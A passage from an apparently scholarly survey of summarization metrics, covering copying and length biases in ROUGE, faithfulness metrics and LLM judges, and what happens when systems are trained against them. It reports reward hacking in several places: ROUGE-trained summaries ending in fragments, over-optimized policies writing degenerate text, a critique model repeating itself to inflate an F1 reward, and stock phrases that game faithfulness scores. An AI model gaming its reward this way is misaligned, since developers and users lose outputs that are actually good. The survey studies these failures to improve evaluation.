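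In another of their tests, which rebuilt each summary one sentence at a time, ROUGE-1 tended to fall as the summary became complete. If the original summary is the reference, this cannot happen to any single summary, because every added word matches and F1 rises towards 1. The average probably fell because short summaries are complete after a sentence or two and drop out of the later averages, leaving long summaries that are still far from complete. The same distortion could affect the judges' results on this test.

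A better experiment on summaries would follow the design that Zhang and colleagues used for translations. One model would rewrite each summary at several lengths, people would confirm that the versions are equally good, and the judge would compare the rewrites only with one another. Any advantage from the model's style would then apply to every version, so any remaining preference could be attributed to length.

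## Experiments that separate copying from faithfulness

FactCC and DAE correlate more strongly with density than with human ratings of faithfulness, but in ordinary data the summaries that copy most are also usually faithful. To test whether a metric rewards copying itself, researchers need summaries that copy the source but mislead, or that reword it correctly.

An invented news item can produce both: "The town opened its new bridge on Monday. On Tuesday a lorry caught fire in a nearby tunnel. Three people are now in hospital." Here are two 14-word summaries of it:

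| Summary | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| "The town opened its new bridge on Monday. Three people are now in hospital." | 1.00 | 7.1 |
| "A tunnel fire put three people in hospital the day after the bridge opened." | 0.79 | 1.1 |

The top summary copies two sentences exactly, but readers will think there was an accident on the bridge. The bottom summary is accurate. A metric that depended on density would score the misleading summary much higher. A metric that checks one sentence at a time would not penalize it, because the article supports each copied sentence.

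### Copied summaries that mislead

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often this happens. They collected summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 16 extractive systems, a total of 1,600 summaries made entirely of copied text. Two annotators checked each summary for five types of error and resolved disagreements about the first four by discussion. The fifth type is more subjective, so an error of that type counted only if both annotators marked it.

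| Error type | What goes wrong | Summaries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "he" or "that" refers to something different than in the article | 63 (3.9%) |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word has no clear referent | 247 (15.4%) |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or sentence fragment connects to the wrong text and implies something false | 18 (1.1%) |
| Incomplete discourse | The text that a linking word or fragment depends on is missing | 171 (10.7%) |
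| Other misleading information | The selection gives a wrong impression in some other way | 79 (4.9%) |
| At least one of these | | 484 (30.3%) |

One article reports that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest and that an Indian army team plans to clean up the tons of trash climbers leave behind. One system's summary omitted the trash, so "That's why" seemed to refer to the failed climbs. Another put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", implying that they died because of the clean-up. A summary of a different story mentioned the football players and wrestlers in a steak-eating contest but omitted the 124-pound woman who beat them.

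The 30 per cent figure includes errors that confuse the reader or leave a false impression without stating anything the article does not support. Only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse produce unsupported statements, and together they affect at most 81 summaries, or 5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 30 per cent of abstractive summaries on the same dataset contained unsupported content. Under the strict definition of faithfulness, copying therefore helped a great deal, at least compared with the abstractive systems of 2018.

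Two of the 16 systems are "oracles", which can't be used in practice because they need the human reference to pick the passages with the highest ROUGE score. They account for 167 of the 578 errors in the table. Summaries made of the article's first three sentences had only 5 errors in 100 summaries, although they are copied text too. The number of errors depends mostly on whether the copied sentences were next to each other in the article.

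Density partly captures this, because three consecutive sentences form one copied run, while three scattered sentences of the same length form three runs and have a third of the density. Density would probably have predicted some of these errors, though Zhang and colleagues did not test it. Coverage could not have predicted them, because it is close to 1 for every extractive summary.

### How well metrics detect these errors

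Zhang and colleagues compared five existing metrics with the number of error types found in each summary. QuestEval is a question-answering metric, and BERTScore precision here measures similarity to the article, not to a reference. A positive correlation in the table means a metric gives worse scores to summaries with more error types.

| Metric | Single summaries | System averages |
|---|---|---|
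| ROUGE-2 | −0.04 | −0.71 |
| DAE | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| FactCC | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| QuestEval | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| ExtEval | 0.54 | 0.96 |

FactCC and DAE rarely detect these errors in individual summaries. DAE's average error score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.02 or lower for every system, so it treated nearly all the copied text as supported. FactCC's score was at least 0.90 for 15 of the systems.

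The exception was the oracle that extracts parts of sentences, which scored 0.77 and had the most human-marked errors. FactCC's high system-level correlation depends heavily on this one system. Leaving it out and recalculating from the published averages lowers the correlation from 0.75 to about 0.3. FactCC's training examples included verbatim source sentences labeled consistent, so the metric may have reacted to the broken sentences rather than to what they implied.

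These results could mean that the metrics reward copying or that they cannot connect sentences. DAE checks grammatical links within a sentence, and FactCC scores each sentence separately and averages the results. Even with no preference for copied wording, neither could detect that "he" refers to a different person from one sentence to the next. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BERTScore did better because its embeddings depend on context. If so, it may be detecting the gaps between scattered extracts.

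ExtEval, the researchers' own metric, checks for the errors directly. A coreference program groups words that refer to the same person or thing, separately for the article and the summary. If a word belongs to different groups in the two texts, ExtEval reports an incorrect coreference. If a group in the summary starts with a pronoun or a phrase such as "the man", and the article had introduced that person earlier, it reports an incomplete one. A third check detects linking words and sentence fragments whose neighbouring text is missing, and a fourth measures how far the summary's sentiment differs from the article's. ExtEval adds up the four results.

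ExtEval's correlation of 0.54 is probably optimistic. The annotators worked with colour-coded output from the same coreference program that ExtEval uses, although they were told to treat it with caution. The researchers also built ExtEval's lists of pronouns and linking words from terms that were frequent in their own data. On four extractive systems from *SummEval*, ExtEval's correlation with expert ratings of individual summaries was only 0.10, compared with 0.13 for BERTScore precision.

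A manual check found that 28 of the 32 coreference errors the detector reported were real, while the annotators had marked about 60. Given those counts, the detector's output should correlate with the annotators' labels at about 0.6. The reported correlation is only 0.25, probably because the annotators missed some of the 28 or labeled them as another type. A simple program that replaces the faulty word with the right name fixed 16 of the 28.

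### True statements in a misleading order

Language-model judges can read a whole summary at once, which should help them catch errors that arise between sentences. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this by changing the order of events. GPT-4o-mini split 1,303 human-written summaries of books and television episodes into events, and the researchers shuffled the events within each summary. The model then wrote a new text that presented the events as happening in the new order. In their example, a man's violence causes a woman to leave him and go out with someone else. The reordered version contains the same events but makes the violence seem to result from her going out.

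The score below is the chance that a metric ranks a correct summary above a misleading one, averaged over four levels of shuffling. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Metric | What it checks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 63.5% |
| AlignScore | Each sentence | 56.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | Each sentence | 55.9% |
| ROUGE-L | Word overlap | 54.1% |
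| FactScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Each fact | 50.5% |

The first and last rows are the most useful to compare because both use the same language model. Splitting the text into separate facts removed nearly all of the model's ability to detect the misleading summaries. Zheng and colleagues' own metric, which also checks the order of events, scored over 8 per cent higher than the existing metrics that check sentences or facts.

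Even GPT-4o-mini did poorly, and its score fell to 58.6 per cent when only 5 to 15 per cent of the event pairs were out of order. Some of this could be a preference for its own writing, since people wrote the correct summaries and the model wrote the misleading ones. Fang and colleagues found that judge models tend to prefer generated summaries, even those written by small models, to human ones. The results show that a metric can fail to detect a misleading summary made of true statements, but they do not show that copied wording was the reason, because the misleading summaries are not verbatim copies of the source.

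### Adding a copied sentence to a faulty summary

Ramprasad and Wallace added source text directly to summaries. They used summaries that annotators had found to contain errors, each paired with a minimally corrected version. A faithfulness metric should score the corrected version higher, and an edit that corrects nothing should change the score much less than the correction does.

For one of these edits, a GPT-4 model added a source sentence as unrelated to the summary as possible and left the original error in place. QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, didn't give such summaries disproportionately high scores, but the other four metrics did, often raising the score at least as much as they did for the real correction.

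A small increase is reasonable if the metric averages over sentences. Suppose a summary has *n* sentences and one is unsupported. Correcting that sentence raises the supported share by 1/*n*, while adding one supported sentence raises it by

$$\frac{n}{n+1}-\frac{n-1}{n}=\frac{1}{n(n+1)}$$

The added sentence should therefore bring only 1/(*n* + 1) of the gain from a correction, which is a quarter for a three-sentence summary. The observed fraction was often larger. This can happen because the metrics overvalue copied text, but also because their scores barely respond to corrections. SummaC-Conv's scores, for example, didn't rise for corrected summaries.

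Ramprasad and Wallace also raised scores without copying anything. They searched high-scoring summaries for common word pairs and found the phrase "the document discusses". This fragment contains no claim about any article, yet it scored more than 0.2 points higher than real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which all use a scale from 0 to 1. Scores also rose by 0.10 to 0.15 when they ended a summary with the fragment or with a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document.

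Averaging seems to explain some of these gains. In an example the researchers picked, MiniCheck scored an unsupported claim about water at 0.005 and the fragment at 0.98. Together they scored 0.49, their average. Adding any sentence that a metric scores as supported can mask an error in this way, and a developer can always get such a sentence by copying from the source.

GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed when the researchers added these phrases. Of the six metrics, only GPT-4o-mini consistently scored corrected summaries higher while staying fairly stable under harmless edits.

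### Rewording a correct summary

The opposite test changes the wording and keeps the meaning. Ramprasad and Wallace had GPT-4 paraphrase summaries, simplify them, replace words with synonyms and rephrase statements with negation. SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore were overly sensitive to such edits, and some metrics' scores changed more than they did when errors were corrected. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to negated versions, such as "did not realize the test was not that day" in place of "wrongly believed the test was that day".

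Negation has little to do with copying, so a lower score after a negation edit suggests that the metric handles logic poorly. Paraphrases and synonyms remove copied words, so a metric that favours copied text would be expected to score them lower. But the results group score changes by type of edit, not by how much copying each edit removed. The summaries also came from large language models, which tend to reword the source, so there may have been little copying to remove.

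*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) repeated these edits on summaries of science-fiction stories, European court judgments and computer science papers. On the court summaries, AlignScore fell considerably under paraphrasing, and BARTScore, the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source, fell under nearly every edit. Scores from a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck changed very little except under negation. The paper describes UniEval as sensitive to most edits in its results but as relatively robust in its conclusion.

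Some of the apparent stability may come from low starting scores, which have little room to fall. With one source sentence as evidence, MiniCheck gave the unedited story summaries an average of only 0.11, even though experts had written them. BARTScore gave them 0.03. The court summaries started higher, at 0.47 for MiniCheck and 0.15 for BARTScore. Negation affected MiniCheck more in the court summaries than in any others, and so did rewording for BARTScore.

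Most of these metrics also cannot process a long document, so Mujahid and colleagues compared each summary sentence only with the source sentences whose embeddings were most similar to it. Paraphrasing the summary sentence can change which source sentences it is compared with. A lower score may therefore come from worse evidence rather than from the metric's response to the new wording.

The results are more favourable for language-model judges. Ramprasad and Wallace found stable scores, and Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell both the correct and the misleading summaries in a different narrative style, for instance with flashbacks. GPT-4o-mini's scores had similar distributions before and after, and other metrics showed comparable patterns. Two studies with different texts found that GPT-4o-mini's scores don't depend much on the exact wording.

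That is evidence against a strong preference for copied text, but neither study compared heavily copied summaries with accurate rewordings of the same content. Zheng and colleagues started from summaries that people had already written in their own words. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also have been scoring its own writing, since it did the retelling, and Ramprasad and Wallace name it in one place as the model that wrote their edits.

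A judge whose scores depend little on wording can still fail to rely on the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini Wikipedia articles altered to contain false claims. A faithful summary of such an article repeats the false claim, while one that states the truth is unfaithful. The judge scored the unfaithful summary higher in 3.1 per cent of cases with altered articles and 0.2 per cent with unaltered ones. The errors remain rare, but with the altered articles the judge was apparently using what it had learned in training.

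### Errors in real outputs

Edited summaries may differ from anything a system would write, so a metric could fail on them and still work well on normal summaries. No ordinary summarizer adds "the document discusses" to its output, and few would present a whole story in the wrong order. Language models made most of the edits, and people checked only samples or none, so some edits meant to be harmless may have introduced errors.

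Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, avoided this problem by using existing outputs. They tested five faithfulness metrics, including GPT-4-turbo and the larger MiniCheck model, on 11 datasets in which people had labeled claims as supported or unsupported. They measured the share of each claim's word pairs that also appear in the source, then sorted the claims into five groups from low to high overlap.

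All five metrics often accepted unsupported claims that shared most of their word pairs with the source, catching only about half of them in summarization and long-form question answering. They also rejected more of the supported claims when the wording was far from the source. Their scores would therefore underrate the faithfulness of a system that rewords well, and could overrate that of a system that makes small changes to copied sentences.

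This is the best evidence that a language-model judge can favour copied wording, and it seems to conflict with GPT-4o-mini's stability under edits. But claims with high and low overlap differ in other ways too. An unsupported claim with high overlap may have just one wrong name or number, which is hard for any reader to notice, and a supported claim with low overlap may require an inference. So the judge may be making more mistakes because these claims are harder, without preferring copied words. Godbole and Jia also acknowledge that some human labels may be wrong. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and newer judges may do better on the harder claims.

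The errors also did not reverse any clear ranking. When one system was significantly better than another according to the human labels, none of the five metrics scored the worse system significantly higher. However, each dataset had at most six systems, and most pairs were too close to separate.

Godbole and Jia also ran the larger MiniCheck model on the same claims twice, first with full documents and then with the documents split into pieces of 500 tokens (words or parts of words). Some claims combine words from distant parts of a document, so no single piece contains them all. For these claims, splitting changed the result from supported to unsupported more than 10 per cent of the time on 8 of 11 datasets. The reverse change happened less than 5 per cent of the time on every dataset. A metric that splits documents therefore penalizes summaries that combine information from different places,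 even if it has no preference for copied wording.

Trained metrics can also do worse than simple measures such as word overlap. *Real-World Summarization* reports this for most trained methods when evaluating the faithfulness of hotel descriptions, a kind of text most of them had not been trained on. Overlap predicts faithfulness well when errors usually bring in new words, but it cannot detect an error made entirely of the source's own words, like the one in the bridge summary.

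## Training on a metric and the growth of summaries

If a metric gives higher scores to longer summaries, training a system to score well on it should make the system's summaries longer. Whether readers like the longer summaries depends on what the extra words contain and how the training is constrained.

### Training on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained the same neural system on CNN/DailyMail in three ways. Supervised training teaches the system to predict each word of the reference from the reference words before it. The system gets little practice continuing from its own mistakes, and training penalizes any wording that differs from the reference.

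Reinforcement learning scores whole summaries instead. For each article the system writes one summary, ŷ, by always taking the most probable next word, and another, *yˢ*, by drawing each word at random according to its probability. With *r* as the ROUGE-L score and *x* as the article, training minimizes

$$L_{\text{RL}} = \left(r(\hat y) - r(y^s)\right)\sum_t \log p\left(y^s_t \mid y^s_1,\dots,y^s_{t-1},x\right)$$

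Training makes the random summary more probable if it scores higher than ŷ, because the bracketed term is then negative, and less probable if it scores lower. The third method minimizes a weighted sum of this loss and the supervised loss.

Five crowd workers rated each system's summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
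| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone raised ROUGE-1 by 2.9 points, yet people rated these summaries the worst on both questions. The most common fault was a run of short, broken sentences at the end. One summary of a story about the racing driver Jenson Button ends with fragments such as "In 11 races" and "And". It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised system's readable summary of the same story scored 41.6.

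Fragments like these can raise ROUGE while adding few words. A stray "in" adds one word to the summary, and it also adds one match if the reference contains an unmatched "in". Paulus and colleagues do not report average lengths, so it is unclear how much the fragments lengthened the summaries.

The paper also reports that when ROUGE-2 replaced ROUGE-L as the reward, the summaries almost always reached the maximum length and often stopped abruptly. The threshold for raising F1 helps explain this. At the supervised system's ROUGE-2 score, extra text raises F1 if just over 7 per cent of its word pairs match, whereas for ROUGE-L about 18 per cent of the added words must extend the matching sequence. Word pairs also match less often than single words, so the threshold may not be the whole explanation. The paper reports its results as F1 but does not specify whether the reward was F1 or recall,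 which extra words cannot lower.

The mixed method kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and got the best human ratings. Other researchers adopted it quickly. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) used a mixed loss in all its reinforcement learning experiments to keep the summaries readable, and *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) excluded the system trained only on ROUGE from its comparison because of that system's poor readability. A mixed loss limits how far training can exploit ROUGE but doesn't fix ROUGE's faults. According to Gehrmann, later metrics that compare meaning instead of words greatly reduced this kind of exploitation.

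### A reward learned from human choices

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI replaced ROUGE with a reward model. They used posts from Reddit, where people often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). To limit the effect of length on quality, they kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (very roughly 18 to 36 words).

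Raters made about 65,000 choices between two summaries of the same post. The reward model gives each summary a score *r*, and training fits the scores so that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The researchers then trained a summarizer by reinforcement learning, starting from a supervised model. The full reward for a summary *y* of a post *x* is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

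where π is the probability that a model gives to the summary. The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It is large when the trained system often writes something that the starting model would rarely have written. This matters because the reward model has seen only certain kinds of summary and may score unfamiliar ones badly.

The log ratio averaged over the system's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It reached 14 for the main system, which had 6.7 billion parameters, so with β at 0.05 the average penalty was 0.7. This penalty was substantial, because under the preference formula a reward difference of 0.7 corresponds to winning 67 per cent of comparisons.

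However, the penalty does little to stop summaries from growing within the token limit. Suppose a quarter of the starting model's summaries are already close to 48 tokens, and training makes the system write only summaries of that length. Each becomes four times as probable, so the penalty is 0.05 × log 4, or about 0.07. The reward model would need to favour the longer summaries only slightly, at odds of about 52 to 48, to offset this penalty.

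The systems trained on human choices tended to write near the upper length limit. Raters preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter system's summaries to the posters' own about 70 per cent of the time. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter system's summaries 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a supervised system ten times its size. ROUGE would not have shown the improvement, because the systems trained on human choices scored slightly lower on it than the supervised ones.

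### Length and copying as predictors of human choices

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how well simple properties predict which of two summaries a rater will choose. Both summaries in each pair came from the same system at the same settings, so quality differences between systems could not affect the result. *SummEval* cannot provide this within-input comparison.

They measured copying as the longest sequence of word pairs that a summary shares with the source, with gaps allowed, divided by the number of word pairs in the summary. The table shows how often each predictor agreed with a rater. The last column is for a supervised system trained on CNN/DailyMail, and the others are for Reddit posts.

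| Predictor | 1.3B supervised | 6.7B supervised | 6.7B trained on human choices | 6.7B supervised, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| Longer summary | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |
| More copying | 58.0% | 56.4% | 52.7% | 49.6% |

On the supervised Reddit summaries, ROUGE predicts choices about as well as length or copying does, even though it uses a human reference. On news, always picking the longer summary beats ROUGE by 7 points and comes within about 4 points of the reward model. The news summaries average 300 characters with a standard deviation of 103, so their lengths can vary much more than those of Reddit summaries confined to 24 to 48 tokens. Copying does not predict choices on news, perhaps because the system copies so much in every summary.

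ROUGE's agreement with raters fell from about 57 per cent to about 50 per cent once the summaries came from the system trained on human choices. Raters also agreed less with one another on these summaries, which suggests that the pairs were harder to separate. A rough calculation can allow for this. If every rater departs from the majority's choice equally often on all pairs, and two raters agree with frequency *A*, then disagreement shrinks any predictor's lead over 50 per cent by a factor of

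$$\sqrt{2A-1}$$

The factor is 0.65 for the 6.7B supervised system and 0.46 for the system trained on human choices. ROUGE's lead of 6.9 points should therefore have shrunk to about 4.9, not to zero. The rater agreement of 60.4 per cent has a standard error of 5.9 points, so the estimate is imprecise, but ROUGE seems to have become less informative as the summaries improved.

The same factor, 0.65, helps in judging whether the reward model favours longer summaries more than its raters do. On the 6.7B supervised summaries, the reward model chose the longer one 60.3 per cent of the time, and individual raters did so 56.9 per cent of the time. Dividing the raters' 6.9-point excess over 50 per cent by 0.65 implies that the majority of raters would have chosen the longer summary in about 61 per cent of pairs. The difference between the reward model and individual raters could therefore be due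 to noise in the raters' choices. On news, the reward model chose the longer summary 64.7 per cent of the time, which is below the estimate of 71 per cent for the majority.

### Edits that shorten a summary

A different test did find a bias toward longer summaries. Raters edited summaries to improve them, and other people and the 6.7B reward model then compared each edited version with the original. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred the edited version 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for people. (The paper's appendix gives 66.0 and 76.2 per cent.) When the edit made the summary longer, the rates were similar, and the appendix gives 89.2 per cent for the reward model and 88.6 per cent for people.

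People who edited these summaries to improve them usually made them longer. The averages in the appendix imply that only about 24 per cent of the edits shortened the summary. Longer summaries in the training data therefore probably tended to have better content. A model that learned this pattern would judge most pairs correctly but misjudge those in which the summary was improved by shortening it.

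The reward models show the same weakness on some artificial summaries. The researchers compared a post's title with the same title written twice, which doubles the length and adds no information. The 1.3B model preferred the single title 84.6 per cent of the time, but the larger 6.7B model did so only 58.4 per cent of the time. The larger model did better on another test, which used posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries, although the posters were not asking for advice. The 6.7B model preferred the original 74.5 per cent of the time and the 1.3B model only 34.3 per cent. Many of the other posts in the training data do ask for advice, so the smaller model had probably learned to reward the phrase itself.

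### Selecting and training harder

Even a good reward model should fail if a system pushes its score high enough. Stiennon and colleagues tested this with best-of-*N* selection from up to 2,048 outputs per post from the 1.3B supervised system. They selected summaries by ROUGE, by their two main reward models and by an earlier reward model trained on about three quarters as much data, then asked raters to compare the selected summaries with the references.

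Selecting summaries by ROUGE worked best at a smaller *N* than selecting by any of the reward models, and its best result was substantially worse. Quality also seemed to fall faster beyond that point. This decline means that, among the highest-scoring outputs, a higher score went with lower quality, which is the failure Gehrmann warns about.

The paper does not report how long the selected summaries were, but the pairwise data allow an estimate. On outputs of the same 1.3B system, ROUGE scored the longer summary higher in 58.6 per cent of pairs, and the 6.7B reward model did so in 54.3 per cent. If scores and lengths are jointly normal, the correlation between score and length among summaries of the same input is about 0.27 for ROUGE and 0.13 for the reward model. Best-of-64 selection would then lengthen summaries by about 0.6 standard deviations with ROUGE and 0.3 with the reward model.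 Both increases are modest, so length alone is unlikely to explain the poor results with ROUGE.

Gehrmann criticizes the study for using ROUGE as the main baseline without testing existing metrics that compare meaning. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model trained on this task selects summaries better than ROUGE does, but not whether it would have outperformed the best metrics of the time.

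Reinforcement learning can move a system much further from the original than best-of-*N* selection can. The KL divergence of best-of-*N* from the original system is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is only 6.6 for 2,048 outputs. The researchers trained a series of systems against an earlier reward model, varying the penalty for drifting from the original. Human preference improved with light training. With more training, it fell while the reward model's predictions stayed high, and eventually higher predicted reward went with lower human preference.

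"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" includes samples from a system that had reached a KL divergence of 250. In his own summary, one poster describes himself as a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wants to take up gymnastics. The system's summary calls him a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" the hobby, and ends with a plea to change a "policy" that the original does not mention. The same phrases recur in its summaries of posts about rent, fridges and girlfriends.

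The gymnastics summary has 34 words, twice as many as its reference. A summary about a roommate's rent also has 34 words, but its reference has 43. The researchers describe the samples as long, but the token limit capped their length, so most of the damage is in the wording.

### Correcting the preference for length

Because the systems had learned to write longer summaries, Stiennon and colleagues estimated how often raters would prefer them to references of equal length. They fitted a logistic regression to individual comparisons. If *p* is the probability that a rater prefers a summary from source *i* to one from source *j*, and *L* is length, the model can be written as

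$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_i-a_j+b\,\log\frac{L_i}{L_j}$$

Each source (a system or the set of human references) has its own quality term *a*, and *b* measures the effect of relative length. Setting the length ratio to 1 makes the last term zero, which leaves the model's estimate of the preference due to factors other than length.

In an invented example, raters prefer a system 70 per cent of the time, its summaries are 1.25 times as long as the references, and *b* is 1. The log odds of 70 per cent are 0.847, and the length term, *b* × log 1.25, is 0.223. Subtracting the length term leaves 0.624, or a preference of 65 per cent. *b* would have to be about 3.8 to reduce the preference to 50 per cent.

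The real correction had a similar effect, lowering the rate at which evaluators preferred the 6.7B system's summaries to the references by about 5 points, to about 65 per cent. Length also explained about a third of the system's advantage over the supervised system of the same size. The system trained on human choices still beat the supervised one in every length group.

The regression assumes that length has the same effect for every system, which is questionable because extra words are worth more from a system that uses them well. The regression also treats useful and useless words alike. A summary that is longer because it mentions the poster's main problem loses as much credit as one that is longer because it repeats itself.

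### Exploiting length or adding content

The summaries may have grown longer because training exploited a bias, or because raters wanted more content than the supervised summaries contained. Human raters expressed the 70 per cent preference, so a system could not have achieved it by exploiting an error that only the reward model makes. If the extra length gave the summaries an unfair advantage, the raters must have overvalued length.

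There is good evidence that the raters wanted the content. Their edits lengthened the summaries about three times out of four. When raters scored separate qualities, the systems trained on human choices improved on all of them, particularly coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information the summary includes. The instructions listed conciseness fifth of six criteria and told raters to give more weight to those at the top. In a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, a few extra words can easily add a fact that the reader needs.

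The shortening edits show that the reward model had still learned to overweight length in some cases. The token limit kept this error from doing much harm. Without a limit, a system could have kept adding words after they stopped being useful, and the reward model might have kept scoring the longer summaries higher. The experiment therefore supports the content explanation for short summaries but does not rule out exploitation in longer ones.

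Results on CNN/DailyMail fit this conclusion. Without further training, the 6.7B system wrote news summaries averaging 175 characters, compared with 314 for the references. Its summaries had an average quality rating of 5.25 out of 7, and the references 5.54. Among the system's summaries, an extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.87 points higher. Some of this difference may reflect which articles are easy to summarize, since the comparison is between summaries of different articles. Still, the system probably wrote too little for a news article because it had learned from much shorter texts.

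Length also affects the comparison between the references and lead-3 (an article's first three sentences). Raters gave lead-3 a rating of 6.23, which is 0.69 points above the references, but its summaries are about 50 per cent longer. Among lead-3 summaries, ratings rose by 0.34 points per 100 characters. The researchers used this slope to estimate that lead-3 would be rated 5.68 at the references' length, which reduces its advantage to 0.14 points.

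The result depends heavily on the choice of slope. Among the references, an extra 100 characters goes with only 0.14 more points. Using that slope to adjust the references to lead-3's length would raise their score to 5.77 and leave lead-3 ahead by 0.46. Length could therefore account for anything from a third to four fifths of the original difference.

The researchers read the raters' explanations to find out what else was wrong. In 20 of 143 comparisons, raters had scored lead-3 at least 3 points higher than the reference. Thirteen of those references omitted a key point, often because the writer assumed that the reader had seen the headline, and ten contained information that was not in the article. A rater could reasonably mark a summary down for either fault, whatever its length.

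### Recent summarizers

Many recent summarizers are large language models trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each source text, the model writes a group of summaries. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each summary's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and makes summaries with positive results more probable. Training therefore depends on differences in reward between summaries of the same text. A reward that ranks systems correctly can still lengthen the output if it gives higher scores to the longer summaries in each group.

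Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, used GRPO to train a model with half a billion parameters to summarize groups of news articles or scientific abstracts. A larger model extracted topic phrases from each source and from the summary. The reward compared the two sets of phrases, combining coverage of the source's topics with precision, which is how closely the summary's topics resemble the source's.

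In initial trials by Li and colleagues, summaries grew to as much as five times the target length. The reward's design could have contributed, because the larger model extracts five phrases from a summary however long it is, and extra text does not lower precision as long as those five phrases still fit the source. But Li and colleagues do not specify which reward they used in the trials. They mention the excess while comparing ways to control length, and note that language models often do not follow length instructions, so the model's summaries may have been too long before training began.

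They rewarded keeping to the target length in all their later reinforcement learning runs, and in some they also rewarded ROUGE. Their final results therefore show how the topic reward works with length control, but not how much summaries would grow without it.

*SUMONE* (2026), a summarizer that condenses the history of an AI agent's work, uses a language-model judge in its reward. A second model tries to reconstruct parts of the history from the summary, and the judge scores the reconstruction for precision and recall. Because precision is measured on the reconstruction, it may not discourage extra words in the summary as it normally would. Adding true details to the summary makes the reconstruction easier and need not lower either score. The researchers anticipated that this reward alone "may favor overly long summaries" and added a length penalty.

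A strong length penalty can instead make summaries too short. In *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025), researchers trained a model to shorten job descriptions for a search engine, using a length penalty and a reward from the model that would read the summaries. They believe that very high compression forced the summarizer to drop information.

### Repetition under an F1 reward

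An example from outside summarization shows that a reward can fail even when it includes precision. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to compare two chatbot answers, write critiques of them and choose the better one. Part of the reward measured how closely the critiques matched those written by people, using the same recall and F1 as ROUGE but with a language model counting the matches.

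The first reward was recall, and the model learned to write far too many critiques because each additional one might match something a person had written. Its reward rose while its benchmark performance fell.

After the switch to F1, which should penalize critiques that match nothing, the outputs still became extremely long late in a long training run because the model had begun to repeat identical critiques. The reward for matching human critiques rose to unreasonable levels, and the reward for choosing the better answer fell.

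An invented example shows how repetition could raise F1. A person makes four points, and the model makes four, two of which match the person's. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the model instead writes each matching point three times and the judge counts every copy, six of its eight points match and precision rises to 0.75. Recall stays at 0.5, so F1 rises to 0.6. Wang and colleagues gave the reward only when F1 exceeded 0.5, so the model in this example would have earned the reward just by repeating itself.

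ROUGE caps the number of matches for a repeated word, so repeating it doesn't keep raising the score. Wang and colleagues instead told the judge to check for repeated arguments before comparing the critiques. In a later experiment, they compared a chatbot trained with their finished reward model to one trained with a reward model that had learned only from correct choices. The first chatbot's answers were shorter. On average, four judge models preferred its answers 52 per cent of the time and the other chatbot's 39 per cent of the time, with the rest tied.

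## Training on a metric and the growth of copying

A reward can also push a system towards copying, even if nobody designed the reward to measure it. This happened at OpenAI a year before Stiennon and colleagues published their experiment, in a project that used a similar method and involved several of the same researchers.

### Raters who preferred copied sentences

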